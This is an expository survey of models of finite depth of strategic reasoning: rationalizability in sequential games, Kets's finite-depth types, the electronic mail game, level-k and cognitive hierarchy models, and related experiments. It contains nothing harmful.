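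Brandenburger and colleagues prove that these sequences describe exactly what *m* steps allow in some context, if the game is generic. In a generic game, every strategy that is optimal under some beliefs is the only optimal one under some other beliefs, not counting strategies that always lead to the same result as it does. In other games, the sequences still include everything that *m* steps allow, but may include more.

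Unlike in ordinary elimination, a sequence can stay the same for many rounds and then shrink again. But following the sequences for $2n-1$ rounds is always enough to find everything that is possible across all contexts, where $n$ is the number of strategies of the player who has fewer. In the Out/In game without *E* and *X*, Bob has two strategies, so three rounds are enough.

Allowing every context can make the predictions very weak. In this small game, they rule out only one of Ann's strategies, In-*D*. An experimenter who knew that the players had no reason to think Bob was tough could conclude more from Ann's choice.

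### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma three times and see each other's earlier moves. In each period, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first round of extensive-form rationalizability removes cooperation in the third period, the second round removes it in the second period, and the third round removes it in the first.

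Brandenburger and colleagues find that a player who takes two steps must defect in the third period but can cooperate in some situations in the second. Given her own first move, Ann must plan to defect in the second period after at least one of Bob's two possible first moves, cooperating or defecting. With three steps, she must also defect in the first period. With four or more, she must also plan to defect in the second period if both players defected in the first.

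However many steps she takes, Ann can still plan to cooperate in the second period if she defected in the first and Bob cooperated. Suppose she was certain that he would always defect, so his cooperation surprises her. She may now think that he will cooperate in the second period, and in the third only if she cooperates in the second. She then expects 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating in the second period and defecting in the third, but 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting in both.

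This affects what an experimenter can learn from a subject's choices. If Ann cooperates in the second period, she may still have taken two steps, whatever happened in the first period, even though elimination suggests she hasn't. If she defected in the first period and Bob cooperated, she may have taken any number of steps. But if the experimenter asks Ann for a complete plan and she would cooperate in both second-period situations, she can't have taken two steps in any context.

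### Centipede

In the small centipede game, extensive-form rationalizability eliminates the same strategies as backward induction, round by round. Researchers usually infer that players who continue longer have reasoned fewer steps.

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that this inference is correct for the first mover but not for the second. The table below applies their result to a game with five turns, three for Ann and two for Bob. Each player prefers stopping now to having the other stop next, but prefers stopping at their own next turn to either. At the last turn, Ann prefers stopping to continuing.

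| Plan | Most steps compatible with elimination | Most steps compatible with some context |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: never stop** | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann: stop at her third turn** | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann: stop at her second turn** | 4 | 4 |
| **Ann: stop immediately** | no limit | no limit |
| **Bob: never stop** | 1 | no limit |
| **Bob: stop at his second turn** | 3 | no limit |
| **Bob: stop at his first turn** | no limit | no limit |

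In a context where any rational Ann stops immediately, Bob can have any plan, except that he can't plan never to stop if the game has an even number of turns, because he then moves last. If Ann continues, he can no longer believe that she is rational, so he may expect her to keep going and decide to continue himself.

No context can do the same for Ann. Suppose that both players have common strong belief in rationality and that Ann continues at her first turn. In the longest game that could follow, the last player to continue must have been certain that the other would stop at the next turn, since otherwise the game could have lasted longer. But that player would have done better to stop first, so continuing wasn't rational.

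An experimenter who sees Ann continue can put a limit on the number of steps she has taken. If Bob continues, he may have taken one step or a hundred, and the experimenter can't tell which from his choice alone.

None of this requires players to have infinitely many levels of belief. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that whether Ann has taken *m* steps depends only on her strategy and her beliefs up to order *m*. If two types have the same beliefs up to that order and play the same strategy, either both have taken *m* steps or neither has, even if their higher-order beliefs differ. The types in the model have beliefs of every order only because the formalism defines them that way, and one could replace them with types whose beliefs stop at order *m*.

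## Players whose beliefs stop at a finite order

An ordinary table of types can't describe a player whose beliefs stop at some order, so Kets allows types to be vague about the other player's type. Suppose again that Ann chooses *u* or *d* and Bob chooses *l* or *r*. Each player has four types, and every type is certain of what its row contains.

| Type | Ordinary version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
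| **Ann, *a*₁** | *l*, and Bob is *b*₂ | *l*, and Bob is *b*₁ or *b*₂ |
| **Ann, *a*₂** | *l*, and Bob is *b*₃ | *l*, and Bob is *b*₃ or *b*₄ |
| **Ann, *a*₃** | *r*, and Bob is *b*₄ | *r*, and Bob is *b*₃ or *b*₄ |
| **Ann, *a*₄** | *r*, and Bob is *b*₁ | *r*, and Bob is *b*₁ or *b*₂ |
| **Bob, *b*₁** | *u*, and Ann is *a*₂ | *u*, and Ann is *a*₁ or *a*₂ |
| **Bob, *b*₂** | *u*, and Ann is *a*₃ | *u*, and Ann is *a*₃ or *a*₄ |
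| **Bob, *b*₃** | *d*, and Ann is *a*₄ | *d*, and Ann is *a*₃ or *a*₄ |
| **Bob, *b*₄** | *d*, and Ann is *a*₁ | *d*, and Ann is *a*₁ or *a*₂ |

In the ordinary version, *a*₁ expects *l*. She is certain that Bob is *b*₂, who expects *u*, and that he thinks she is *a*₃, who expects *r*. We can continue like this forever. In the vague version, we get stuck:

1. Type *a*₁ is certain of *l*, which is her first-order belief.
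2. She is certain that Bob is *b*₁ or *b*₂. Both expect *u*, so she is certain that he expects *u*. This is her second-order belief.
3. For a third-order belief, she needs a view on what Bob thinks she expects. Type *b*₁ thinks that she is *a*₁ or *a*₂, who both expect *l*. Type *b*₂ thinks that she is *a*₃ or *a*₄, who both expect *r*. She gives the pair a probability of 1 but has no probability for either member, so she has no third-order belief about her expectations.

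This is different from thinking that *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equally likely. They have the same first-order belief and differ only from the second order up, and *a*₁ doesn't make distinctions that fine. Her depth of reasoning is 2. Formally, an ordinary type of Ann's has a belief in $\Delta(S_B\times T_B)$, while *a*₁ has one in

$$\Delta\big(S_B\times\{\{b_1,b_2\},\{b_3,b_4\}\}\big).$$

Kets takes the idea from Leonard Savage, who described decision-makers as working with a "small world" that leaves out some of the differences between states of a larger one.

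The right way to group Bob's types depends on their beliefs, which depend on how they group Ann's types. Kets avoids this apparent circularity by building the groupings in order of depth, so that each depends only on a coarser one. A player of depth 1 puts all of the other player's types in one group. For depth 2, we split this group according to the probabilities that its members assign to choices. For depth 3, we split the new groups according to the probabilities that their members assign to combinations of a choice and a depth-2 group. The method for finding duplicate types in an ordinary table works in much the same way, except that it continues until no group splits.

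For *a*₁ to lack a third-order belief, the grouped types *b*₁ and *b*₂ must also have different second-order beliefs. Her depth therefore depends on which of Bob's types are in the table as well as on her own row.

### What the new types can represent

Kets proves that every belief hierarchy, whatever its depth, has a type that represents it, and that every type in her framework has a hierarchy of a definite depth. An analyst therefore loses nothing by using types instead of explicit lists. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir had proved the corresponding result for ordinary types in 1985. They also showed that one collection of ordinary types contains all other such collections. Kets proves that no such all-containing collection exists once players can have finite depth.

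A coin that has landed heads or tails illustrates Kets's reason. Suppose Ann has depth 1, so she has an opinion about the coin but doesn't think about Bob's beliefs. In a small table, each of her types is certain of one side, and all of Bob's types think she is right. A larger table adds types of Bob's who think she is wrong. If Ann had infinite depth, she could give the added types probability zero and keep the same beliefs. But with a depth of 1 she has all of Bob's types in one group and can't rule out only some of them, so in the larger table the types she considers possible include some who think she is wrong. Kets shows that this kind of change can affect which strategies are rationalizable, so an analyst who wants to cover every situation has to consider all the tables.

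The 2012 version of the paper uses the same kind of types but focuses on common belief. In one of Kets's examples, Ann and Bob have eye contact, each has a depth of 2, and each has an opinion about the value of some good. Ann has a belief about what Bob thinks the good is worth, but not about what he thinks she thinks it is worth. Yet she believes that they have eye contact, that he believes this, that he believes that she believes it, and so on at every order. She can do this because all the types in each group agree about the eye contact, so she never has to tell them apart.

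A depth of 2 therefore leaves room for some beliefs of higher orders, namely those that depend only on distinctions the player already makes. Such a player can have common belief in a public event even though she can't follow most statements with three or more layers of belief. The 2021 version turns to the question of which hierarchies types can represent. It also lets players be uncertain about each other's attributes, such as their choices, where the 2012 version has them uncertain about a shared fact. (The two versions of the four-type example differ slightly as well, since the third and fourth types swap their beliefs about the other player's type.)

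### Opponents of the same depth

Many models of finite depth require each player to think that the others reason less than she does. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, gives every player a bound on reasoning. A player with a bound of 0 can do anything, and all others best-respond to their beliefs. A type *c* has a bound $k(c)$ and a belief $\nu(c)$ about the other player's type, and whenever the bound is above 0,

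$$\nu(c)\big(\{c' : k(c')<k(c)\}\big)=1.$$

Players can believe anything about the other's bound, as long as they believe it is lower than their own. Level-*k* models, in which everybody expects an opponent exactly one step behind, are a special case. Strzalecki finds two justifications for this requirement in earlier work. The first is that it avoids the circularity of each player best-responding to the other. The second is that a player with a low bound can't work out what a deeper opponent would do, so she has to treat him as a shallower one.

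Heifetz and Kets (2012), in *All Types Naive and Canny*, add players with infinite depth. Finite-depth players still consider only shallower opponents possible, but infinite-depth players can consider opponents of any depth possible, finite or infinite. The model can therefore describe some participants in guessing-game experiments, who understood where unlimited reasoning leads but doubted that everyone else would apply it. It can also describe a player, Ann, who is sure that Bob's depth is infinite but thinks he is unsure about hers. In this model a single collection of types does contain all the others, including Strzalecki's finite types and Mertens and Zamir's infinite types.

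In the four-type example, by contrast, both players have a depth of 2, and neither thinks the other is shallower. Ann can consider an opponent of her own depth because she tracks only his choice and his first-order belief, not all of his reasoning. So requiring players to think others are shallower is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from finite depth. The assumption is also awkward for players of similar ability, because if each thinks the other reasons less deeply, at least one of them is wrong. Heifetz and Kets acknowledge that their model is the less general of the two, but they prefer it for some purposes because it is easier to work with and closer to the models that experimenters use.

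### Equilibrium at finite depth

When players are uncertain about payoffs, the usual solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It consists of a rule for each player that assigns a choice to each of her types, such that every type's choice is a best response given her beliefs and the other player's rule. (The orders of belief now start from payoffs, as in Harsanyi's setting.)

In *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, Kets (2014) extends this concept to players of finite depth by requiring that every type be able to calculate the expected utility of each of her options. If she can, the other player's rule is comprehensible to her.

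Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between two options. Ann has depth 2. She believes that they both want to choose different options, and she is certain that Bob believes they both want to choose the same one. Two of Bob's possible types believe this. One is certain that Ann considers the first option dominant, so he chooses the first. The other is certain that she considers the second option dominant, so he chooses the second. These types differ only in their second-order beliefs, and Ann has no separate probabilities for them, so she can't calculate the expected payoff of either option.

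In Kets's full example, this leaves the game with no equilibrium. The problem does not arise if Ann has infinite depth and is certain that she faces the first of these types, because she then chooses the second option. Adding a third option that gives both players 1 whenever they both choose it also avoids the problem. The game then has an equilibrium in which everyone chooses this option, and this equilibrium is comprehensible because all of Bob's types do the same thing.

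Kets doesn't see the missing equilibria as a defect, because she thinks some rules are too complicated for players of limited depth to reason about. It may then be more sensible to assume that they don't play an equilibrium. She also proves that ordinary types are not a good substitute. If we extend a finite-depth model to infinite depth without changing the beliefs it already specifies, every old equilibrium remains. But for each such extension, there is a game with new equilibria that depend on distinctions the original players couldn't make. The same problem arises for rationalizability.

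In *Quotient Spaces of Boundedly Rational Types*, Cianciaruso and Germano (2011) group a player's own types instead of her opponent's. If Ann has depth ℓ, she must make the same choice at all her types whose beliefs agree up to order ℓ, and she maximises her average payoff over them. Each pair of depths has its own version of Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Neither player has to be shallower than the other, and the depths can be uncertain as long as their probabilities are common knowledge.

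József Sákovics's mirage equilibrium does not assume that kind of common knowledge. It applies to players who act on finitely many orders of belief and may have different priors. Sákovics also generalises Bayesian Nash equilibrium to players who each think the other's hierarchy of beliefs is one order shorter than their own. He shows that this generalisation is the same as mirage equilibrium if all beliefs are certainties.

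### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game is the standard example of a game in which very high orders of belief matter. In the version that Strzalecki analyses, two generals, Ann and Bob, decide separately whether to attack an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table gives Ann's payoffs, and Bob's are symmetrical.

| | Enemy strong | Enemy weak, Bob attacks | Enemy weak, Bob doesn't attack |
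|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann attacks** | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| **Ann doesn't attack** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Ann learns whether the enemy is strong. If it is weak, her computer sends Bob a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability ε, and the exchange stops when one is lost. The generals can't influence the exchange, and each sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

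If it were common knowledge that the enemy is weak, the generals could attack together. The messages bring them close to this. When Ann's computer has sent two messages and Bob's one, for example, each general knows that the enemy is weak and that the other knows it, though Bob doesn't know that Ann knows that he knows. Further messages add further orders of knowledge. Yet the only rationalizable strategy for either general is never to attack, however many messages they exchange. The proof is by induction:

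1. If Ann has sent no message, she knows that the enemy is strong, so she doesn't attack. If Bob has sent none, either the enemy is strong or Ann's first message got lost. The probability that the enemy is strong is 1/(1 + ε), so attacking gives him at most (ε − 2)/(1 + ε). This is negative, and he doesn't attack either.
2. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost or the reply did. The reply can get lost only if her message arrives, so her own message is the more likely one. The probability that it got lost is 1/(2 − ε), and in that case Bob has sent nothing and won't attack. Attacking therefore gives her at most −(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), and she doesn't attack.
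3. If Bob has sent one message and heard nothing more, the same calculation applies. His message probably got lost, in which case Ann has sent only one and won't attack. So he doesn't attack.

The argument continues in the same way for every number of messages. If ε is 0.1, a general always thinks there is a probability of about 0.53 that their own computer's last message was lost. A general who knows that the enemy is weak will attack only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the other general will too. Ruling out an attack by Ann after *n* messages takes 2*n* rounds of elimination.

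Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real generals would behave like this after a long exchange. He suspected that theory and intuition conflict because the theory relies on mathematical induction, which people don't use when they reason.

### How finite depth can restore the attack

In Strzalecki's model, the induction stops sooner. Suppose that players with a bound of 0 always attack. With a bound of *k*, Ann then attacks if she has sent more than *k*/2 messages, and Bob attacks if he has sent more than (*k* − 1)/2. For any fixed distribution of bounds, the probability of an attack therefore approaches 1 as the number of messages grows.

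This still doesn't give a number of messages that is enough for everyone. If all players think the other is exactly one step behind, those with higher bounds need more messages, without limit. The outcome changes if players consider much shallower opponents likely enough. Suppose Ann has sent some messages and gives probability *p* to Bob's being deep enough to hold back if her last message got lost. She is sure that he attacks in all other cases. Attacking is then worth

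$$1-\frac{3p}{2-\varepsilon}$$

to her, so she attacks if *p* is below (2 − ε)/3, which is a little under two thirds when ε is small. If ε is 0.1 and everyone with a bound above 0 gives a probability of at least 0.37 to an opponent with a bound of 0, then one message is enough. A general who has sent it attacks, whatever their own bound.

Strzalecki proves more generally that some number of messages is enough for players with every bound, provided that as bounds increase, players don't keep putting most of their probability on opponents whose bounds are just below their own. The result also allows for players with no bound, if they make up less than a third of the population and know their share. Attacking is a best response for them to the bounded majority. Players' beliefs about others' bounds therefore matter more than the bounds themselves. Raising Ann's bound without changing her beliefs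 about Bob doesn't change her choice. Kets had announced a similar result in 2011, in which the generals can coordinate if one of them thinks it sufficiently likely that the other's depth is finite, even if it may be very high.

These results show that an attack is possible, but not that finite depth makes it likely. In Strzalecki's model, whether anyone else attacks depends on what players with a bound of 0 do. If they never attack, or choose at random with equal odds, as experimenters often assume, everyone else's best response is to hold back. His theorems assume that they attack with a probability above two thirds, although the results would also hold if they held back for the first few messages and attacked after that.

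Cianciaruso and Germano don't need an assumption about players who follow a fixed rule. Suppose Ann has depth 2 in their sense and Bob has infinite depth. Ann can tell whether she has sent no message, one message, or at least two, because these cases differ in whether she knows that the enemy is weak and whether she knows that Bob knows. But she can't tell two messages from three or fifty. There is an equilibrium in which both generals attack once they have sent at least two messages. Ann weighs all those cases together, and attacking goes badly only if her second message got lost, which has probability ε. With the payoffs in the table, her expected payoff from attacking is (1 − ε) − 2ε, so she is willing to attack if ε is at most one third. Bob can distinguish every case, but he also attacks because he knows that she will.

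A similar equilibrium exists for any number of messages, if the depths are right and ε is small enough. But holding back after every number of messages is also always an equilibrium.

The experimental evidence fits finite depth at first, but less well as people repeat the game. Strzalecki cites an experiment reported by Colin Camerer in which people played a version of the game several times with changing partners. In the early repetitions, few of them held back from attacking, and nobody did after six or more messages. With repetition, people wanted more and more messages before they attacked, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. They may have revised their beliefs about the other participants, or had more time to think the game through. The comparison isn't exact, because the theoretical game has no limit on the number of messages.

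### How much very high orders matter

In 2007, Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that the result of the electronic mail game holds quite generally. They assumed that each option is strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. Suppose that Ann has several rationalizable options, given her beliefs about payoffs. For each of these options and any finite order, there is another belief hierarchy that is almost the same as hers up to that order, but under which that option is her only rationalizable one.

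If an analyst measures Ann's beliefs up to the hundredth order, with a tiny error, and two options are rationalizable for her, he can't rule out that her higher-order beliefs leave only the first rationalizable, or only the second. So if he uses Nash equilibrium or some other principle to choose between them, those unmeasured beliefs could make his prediction wrong. In the electronic mail game, the chain of beliefs leads back to a general who won't attack under any circumstances. A chain that led back to someone who considered attacking dominant could instead make attacking the only rationalizable choice.

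Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, object that this theorem depends on the assumption that the players have infinite depth of reasoning, believe that the others do, believe that the others believe it, and so on without end. Heifetz and Kets show that the conclusion can fail if this chain stops anywhere, even after a million steps.

In their example, Ann and Bob decide whether to invest. In good conditions, investing gives 2 if both invest and 1 to a player who invests alone. In bad conditions it gives −1 and −2. Not investing gives 0. If Ann gives good conditions a probability of *p* and thinks Bob will invest with probability *q*, independently of the conditions, investing is worth

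$$p(1+q)+(1-p)(q-2)=3p-2+q.$$

She should invest if *p* is above two thirds and stay out if it is below one third, whatever Bob does. In between, her best choice depends on what he does.

Suppose that *p* is one half and Ann has depth 1. She doesn't think about Bob's beliefs, so as far as she can tell he might do anything, and both options are rationalizable for her. Both remain rationalizable if *p* changes slightly, and she has no higher-order beliefs that could eliminate either one. If Ann instead has depth 2, with the same *p*, and thinks that Bob is like the Ann of depth 1, both options are again rationalizable for her. The same argument can be repeated for every finite depth.

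Now suppose Ann has infinite depth but thinks that Bob's depth is finite and that both options are rationalizable for him. Both are then rationalizable for her too. The same is true if she thinks that Bob has infinite depth but that he thinks hers is finite, and so on for any number of steps. At each step, both options remain rationalizable under small changes in beliefs. The abstract of *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté*, a later extension of the result, describes finite depth as an "extremely remote rumor" that is still enough to preserve both options.

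Heifetz and Kets also reconsider an investment model by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 otherwise, and staying out gives 0. If both know θ exactly and it is between 0 and 1, either option is rationalizable. If each observes θ with a small error, and it is common belief that both have infinite depth, the only rationalizable choice is to invest after a signal above one half and stay out after a signal below it. But if that common belief holds only up to some finite order, both options are rationalizable for a range of signals that grows to cover everything between 0 and 1 as the error shrinks.

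Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem still holds for players who have exact common belief in infinite depth. An analyst who wants to rely on Heifetz and Kets's reply has to find the order at which this belief fails, which may be very high. The reply also depends on which hierarchies count as close. Heifetz and Kets treat a hierarchy that stops at order 5 as far from one that continues to order 6, even if the two agree up to order 5. They reason that an analyst who observes a sixth-order belief can rule out that the player's hierarchy stops at order 5.

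The reply lets an analyst choose between rationalizable options without the risk that tiny changes in beliefs will overturn the choice, but it provides no rule for choosing. Heifetz and Kets construct models with almost-common belief in infinite depth in which every strict equilibrium survives small changes in beliefs. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by choosing differently. When θ is known to be between 0 and one half, "everyone invests" and "nobody invests" are both strict equilibria. Both players are better off if everyone invests, but staying out is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

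## Level-k reasoning compared with k rounds of elimination

Iterated elimination often leaves a player with several strategies and no way to choose between them. Level-*k* models give more definite predictions because they assume a starting point. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule, called the anchor, without reasoning about other players. A level-1 player best-responds to the anchor, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on.

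Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced these models in the mid-1990s to explain experiments. Schipper and Zhou trace the idea back to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern imagined Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty on a train to Dover. Holmes gets off early because he expects Moriarty to be waiting at Dover. A cleverer Moriarty would wait at the earlier station, so Holmes should stay on the train, and so on.

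### The two models

Let the anchor $\alpha_j$ be a probability distribution over player $j$'s strategies. The level-1 strategies $L_i^1$ of the other player, $i$, are the best responses to $\alpha_j$. For *k* > 1,

$$L_i^k=\{s_i : s_i \text{ is a best response to some } \mu\in\Delta(S_j) \text{ with } \mu(L_j^{k-1})=1\}.$$

Experimenters often assume that a level-0 player chooses every option with equal probability. They usually don't expect any participant to be a level-0 player, and such players may exist only in the beliefs of level-1 players.

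In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, players expect a mixture of lower levels. If $f(t)$ is the share of level-*t* players in the population, a level-*k* player thinks that the opponent is at level *t* < *k* with probability

$$\frac{f(t)}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{k-1} f(\ell)}.$$

A level-$k$ player correctly estimates the relative proportions of players at lower levels but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. The usual choice for $f$, the distribution of levels, is the Poisson distribution, $f(t)=e^{-\tau}\tau^t/t!$, where $\tau$ is the average level. If $\tau$ is 1.5, a level-2 player believes that her opponent is level 0 with probability 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6.

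### The guessing game from an anchor of 50

If level-0 players in the two-player guessing game pick every number with equal probability, their average is 50. A level-1 player aims for two thirds of that and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and so on. The table compares these choices with the cognitive hierarchy model for $\tau$ = 1.5 and with the elimination bounds.

| *k* | Level-*k* choice | Cognitive hierarchy choice | Highest number left after *k* rounds | Rounds the level-*k* choice survives |
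|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 | 45 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 22 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 22 | 3 | all |

Schipper and Zhou prove that in any finite one-shot game, whatever the anchor, every level-*k* strategy survives at least *k* rounds of elimination. A level-1 strategy is a best response to the anchor, so by Pearce's lemma it survives the first round. Suppose that all level-(*k* − 1) strategies survive *k* − 1 rounds. A level-*k* strategy is a best response to a belief that opponents play only those strategies. They are all present in every round up to *k*, so nothing can strictly dominate the level-*k* strategy in any of these rounds.

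The proof doesn't work for cognitive hierarchy because players above level 0 in that model always give some probability to a level-0 opponent, who may pick a number that no rational player would. In the table, the model's level-4 player picks 23, which the fourth round eliminates. With $\tau$ = 1.5, players above level 0 never pick a number below 22.

The converse of Schipper and Zhou's result fails. The number 40 survives two rounds of elimination, but no level-*k* player picks it when the anchor is 50. Elimination keeps every strategy that some suitable belief can justify, while level-*k* players hold only beliefs derived from the anchor.

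Level-*k* choices also don't have to settle down as *k* rises. Schipper and Zhou use this game, where Ann's utility comes first.

| | Bob: *L* | Bob: *R* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *U*** | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| **Ann: *D*** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If level-0 players choose at random, Ann's choices from level 1 to level 4 are *U*, *D*, *D*, *U*, and Bob's are *R*, *R*, *L*, *L*. At level 5 both return to their level-1 choices, and the cycle repeats forever, as in the Holmes and Moriarty problem. Elimination removes no choices in this game, so the specific predictions at each level depend entirely on the assumption about level-0 players.

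### Changing the anchor

In the guessing game, an anchor of 100 leads to 67, 45, 30, 20 and so on, which are the elimination bounds. An anchor of 0 leads to 0 at every level. The same choice can therefore belong to many levels. Someone who picks 30 is at level 3 if the anchor is 100, at level 2 if it is 67, and at level 1 if it is 45.

Schipper and Zhou prove that every strategy that survives all rounds of elimination is a level-1 choice for some anchor. For example, 1 is a level-9 choice if the anchor is 50 but a level-1 choice if the anchor is 2. An experimenter who chooses the anchor after seeing the data can therefore assign almost any level to a participant. Schipper and Zhou consider the usual assumptions about anchors extremely useful but necessarily ad hoc, because the model doesn't explain where the first belief comes from.

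The payoffs also affect how much a choice reveals about a player's level. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, considers a game in which two players each choose a number and the one closer to two thirds of the average wins. The lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice at level 1 and every higher level. An experimenter who sees a player choose 0 therefore can't tell these levels apart.

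### Unlimited reasoners who play like level-k players

A level-*k* player's beliefs may stop at some order, but her choices don't prove it. Liu treats the level as only a label, and assumes everyone takes for granted that players with label 0 choose at random and that a player with label *k* expects an opponent with a lower label, in the cognitive hierarchy proportions. Liu proves that common belief in rationality then leads to the choices of the cognitive hierarchy model, except in special cases such as ties. Even players with label 0 are rational in this version, because they are indifferent between all outcomes.

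In Liu's model, a player with label 2 can have beliefs of every order, but her answer doesn't change after two steps, so she has no reason to go further. Observed choices therefore can't distinguish a finite belief hierarchy from an infinite one with these restrictions. A later framework, which the Berlin School of Economics summarises, separates the effect of the assumed depth of reasoning from the effect of beliefs about other people's depth.

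### Games played over time

In a game played over time, Bob may learn something about Ann's level from her moves. Schipper and Zhou propose a version of level-*k* thinking in which a level-*k* player always assumes the opponent has the highest level below *k* that fits the moves so far. If no level from 1 upwards fits, the player goes back to the anchor.

In the Out/In game without *E* and *X*, if the anchor gives the available options equal odds, Ann at level 1 expects 2 from In-*U* and 1 from In-*D*, so she chooses Out, which gives her 3. If Bob sees In, he expects 1 from *L* and 2 from *R*, so at level 1 he chooses *R*. At level 2, Ann expects *R* and again chooses Out. Bob expects Out at level 2. If he sees In, no level he considers fits this move, so he goes back to the anchor and chooses *R*. The same happens at every higher level.

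Forward induction, by contrast, eliminates *R* in the second round and Out in the third. So a level-*k* choice need not survive *k* rounds of this procedure, unlike in one-shot games. The anchor has the same effect as the shared belief that "Bob is tough", because Bob then cannot explain In as a rational move. If the anchor gave *L* a probability above three quarters, Ann would go in and choose *U* at level 1, and Bob would choose *L* at level 2.

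Lin and Palfrey extended the cognitive hierarchy model to such games by letting players update their beliefs about the opponent's level. In the same example, Bob at level 2 starts out unsure whether Ann is at level 0 or level 1. When he sees In, he concludes that she is at level 0. Liu shows that this model also has a counterpart with infinite belief hierarchies, in which players have common strong belief in rationality and the same restrictions on beliefs.

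### Opponents at the same level

Level-*k* players never consider that the opponent may reason as well as they do. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, allow for this. In their model, called NLK, a player thinks that the opponent follows the anchor with probability $\lambda$ and is a player like herself with probability 1 − $\lambda$. In an NLK equilibrium, each player's strategy $s_i^*$ maximises

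$$\lambda\,u_i(s_i,\alpha_j)+(1-\lambda)\,u_i(s_i,s_j^*).$$

The players are level-1 if $\lambda$ is 1 and play a Nash equilibrium if it is 0. In the guessing game with an anchor of 50, both players pick 100$\lambda$/(1 + 2$\lambda$), ignoring rounding. This falls from 33 to 0 as $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0. At $\lambda$ = 0.4 it is 22, which is also the level-2 choice, so a player who picks 22 could be one who thinks the other is probably just like her.

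Levin and Zhang also apply the model to a game in which each player chooses Dove or Hawk. Two Doves get 30 each, two Hawks get nothing, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 70 while the Dove gets 20. With a random anchor, level-*k* players choose Hawk at odd levels and Dove at even ones. In the NLK model, both players choose Hawk if $\lambda$ is above two thirds. Below that, there are equilibria in which one chooses Hawk and the other Dove.

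In a centipede experiment with students and chess players, the best-fitting $\lambda$ was highest when only students played and lowest when only chess players did. This makes sense if chess players expect their opponents to be less naive. But in a guessing game, neither the simplest NLK model nor the simplest level-*k* model predicted people's choices well.

A player may also think that her opponent reasons more deeply than she does, a possibility that the usual models of step-by-step reasoning leave out. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) propose a way to detect behaviour that could come from such a belief.

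### Guesses and requests for money

To measure how far people reason, experimenters usually study games the participants haven't played before. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* points out that people with enough experience of similar games tend to reach equilibrium by learning, which requires much less reasoning about others.

In Nagel's 1995 experiment, people picked numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won a prize. Nagel started from 50 and compared guesses with 33, 22 and so on. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give the first-round mean as 36.73 in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*. Two thirds of that mean is about 24.5, so 22 would have been a good guess. Someone who picked 0 because they expected everyone to reason without limit would have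 been far off.

Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game from 2012 has a more obvious anchor. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. A player who ignores the other would naturally ask for 20, so 20 is the anchor, and level-1, level-2 and level-3 players ask for 19, 18 and 17. In the experiment, 12%, 30% and 32% of participants chose these amounts. Elimination removes none of the amounts, because each one from 11 to 19 is the best response to the next higher one, and 20 is the best response to 11.

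Goeree, Louis and Zhang tested this interpretation in 2018 by arranging the amounts in a row of boxes and giving the bonus for choosing the box directly to the left of the opponent's. In their "Extreme" version, the order was 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A level-1 player should now choose 11, and reaching 19 takes nine steps of reasoning. Yet most people chose 19 or 20. It seems unlikely that rearranging the boxes turned so many of them into level-9 players.

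### Messages between team members

The Extreme game suggests that the assumed anchor can be wrong. To find out where people start, Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski developed a method in 2014 that pairs participants in anonymous teams. Each participant sends their partner a proposed choice and a message arguing for it before reading the partner's. Both then make a final decision, and the computer picks one of the two decisions at random as the team's choice. Participants have a reason to explain their thinking because the message is their only way to influence their partner.

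Wang and colleagues used this method with 72 students at the University of Virginia. Research assistants first read only the messages and noted the lowest level that fitted each one. They then looked at the proposed choices as well and noted the highest level that fitted both message and choice. The table shows how many students had each level as their minimum or maximum in the guessing game and in the 11–20 game with its usual order.

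| Level | Guessing game: minimum | Guessing game: maximum | 11–20 game: minimum | 11–20 game: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 31 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 27 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unclear | 12 | 8 | 13 | 5 |

No message in the guessing game clearly showed three steps of reasoning. Clear signs of it were more common in the 11–20 game, but the students had already played two other versions of that game without learning the results.

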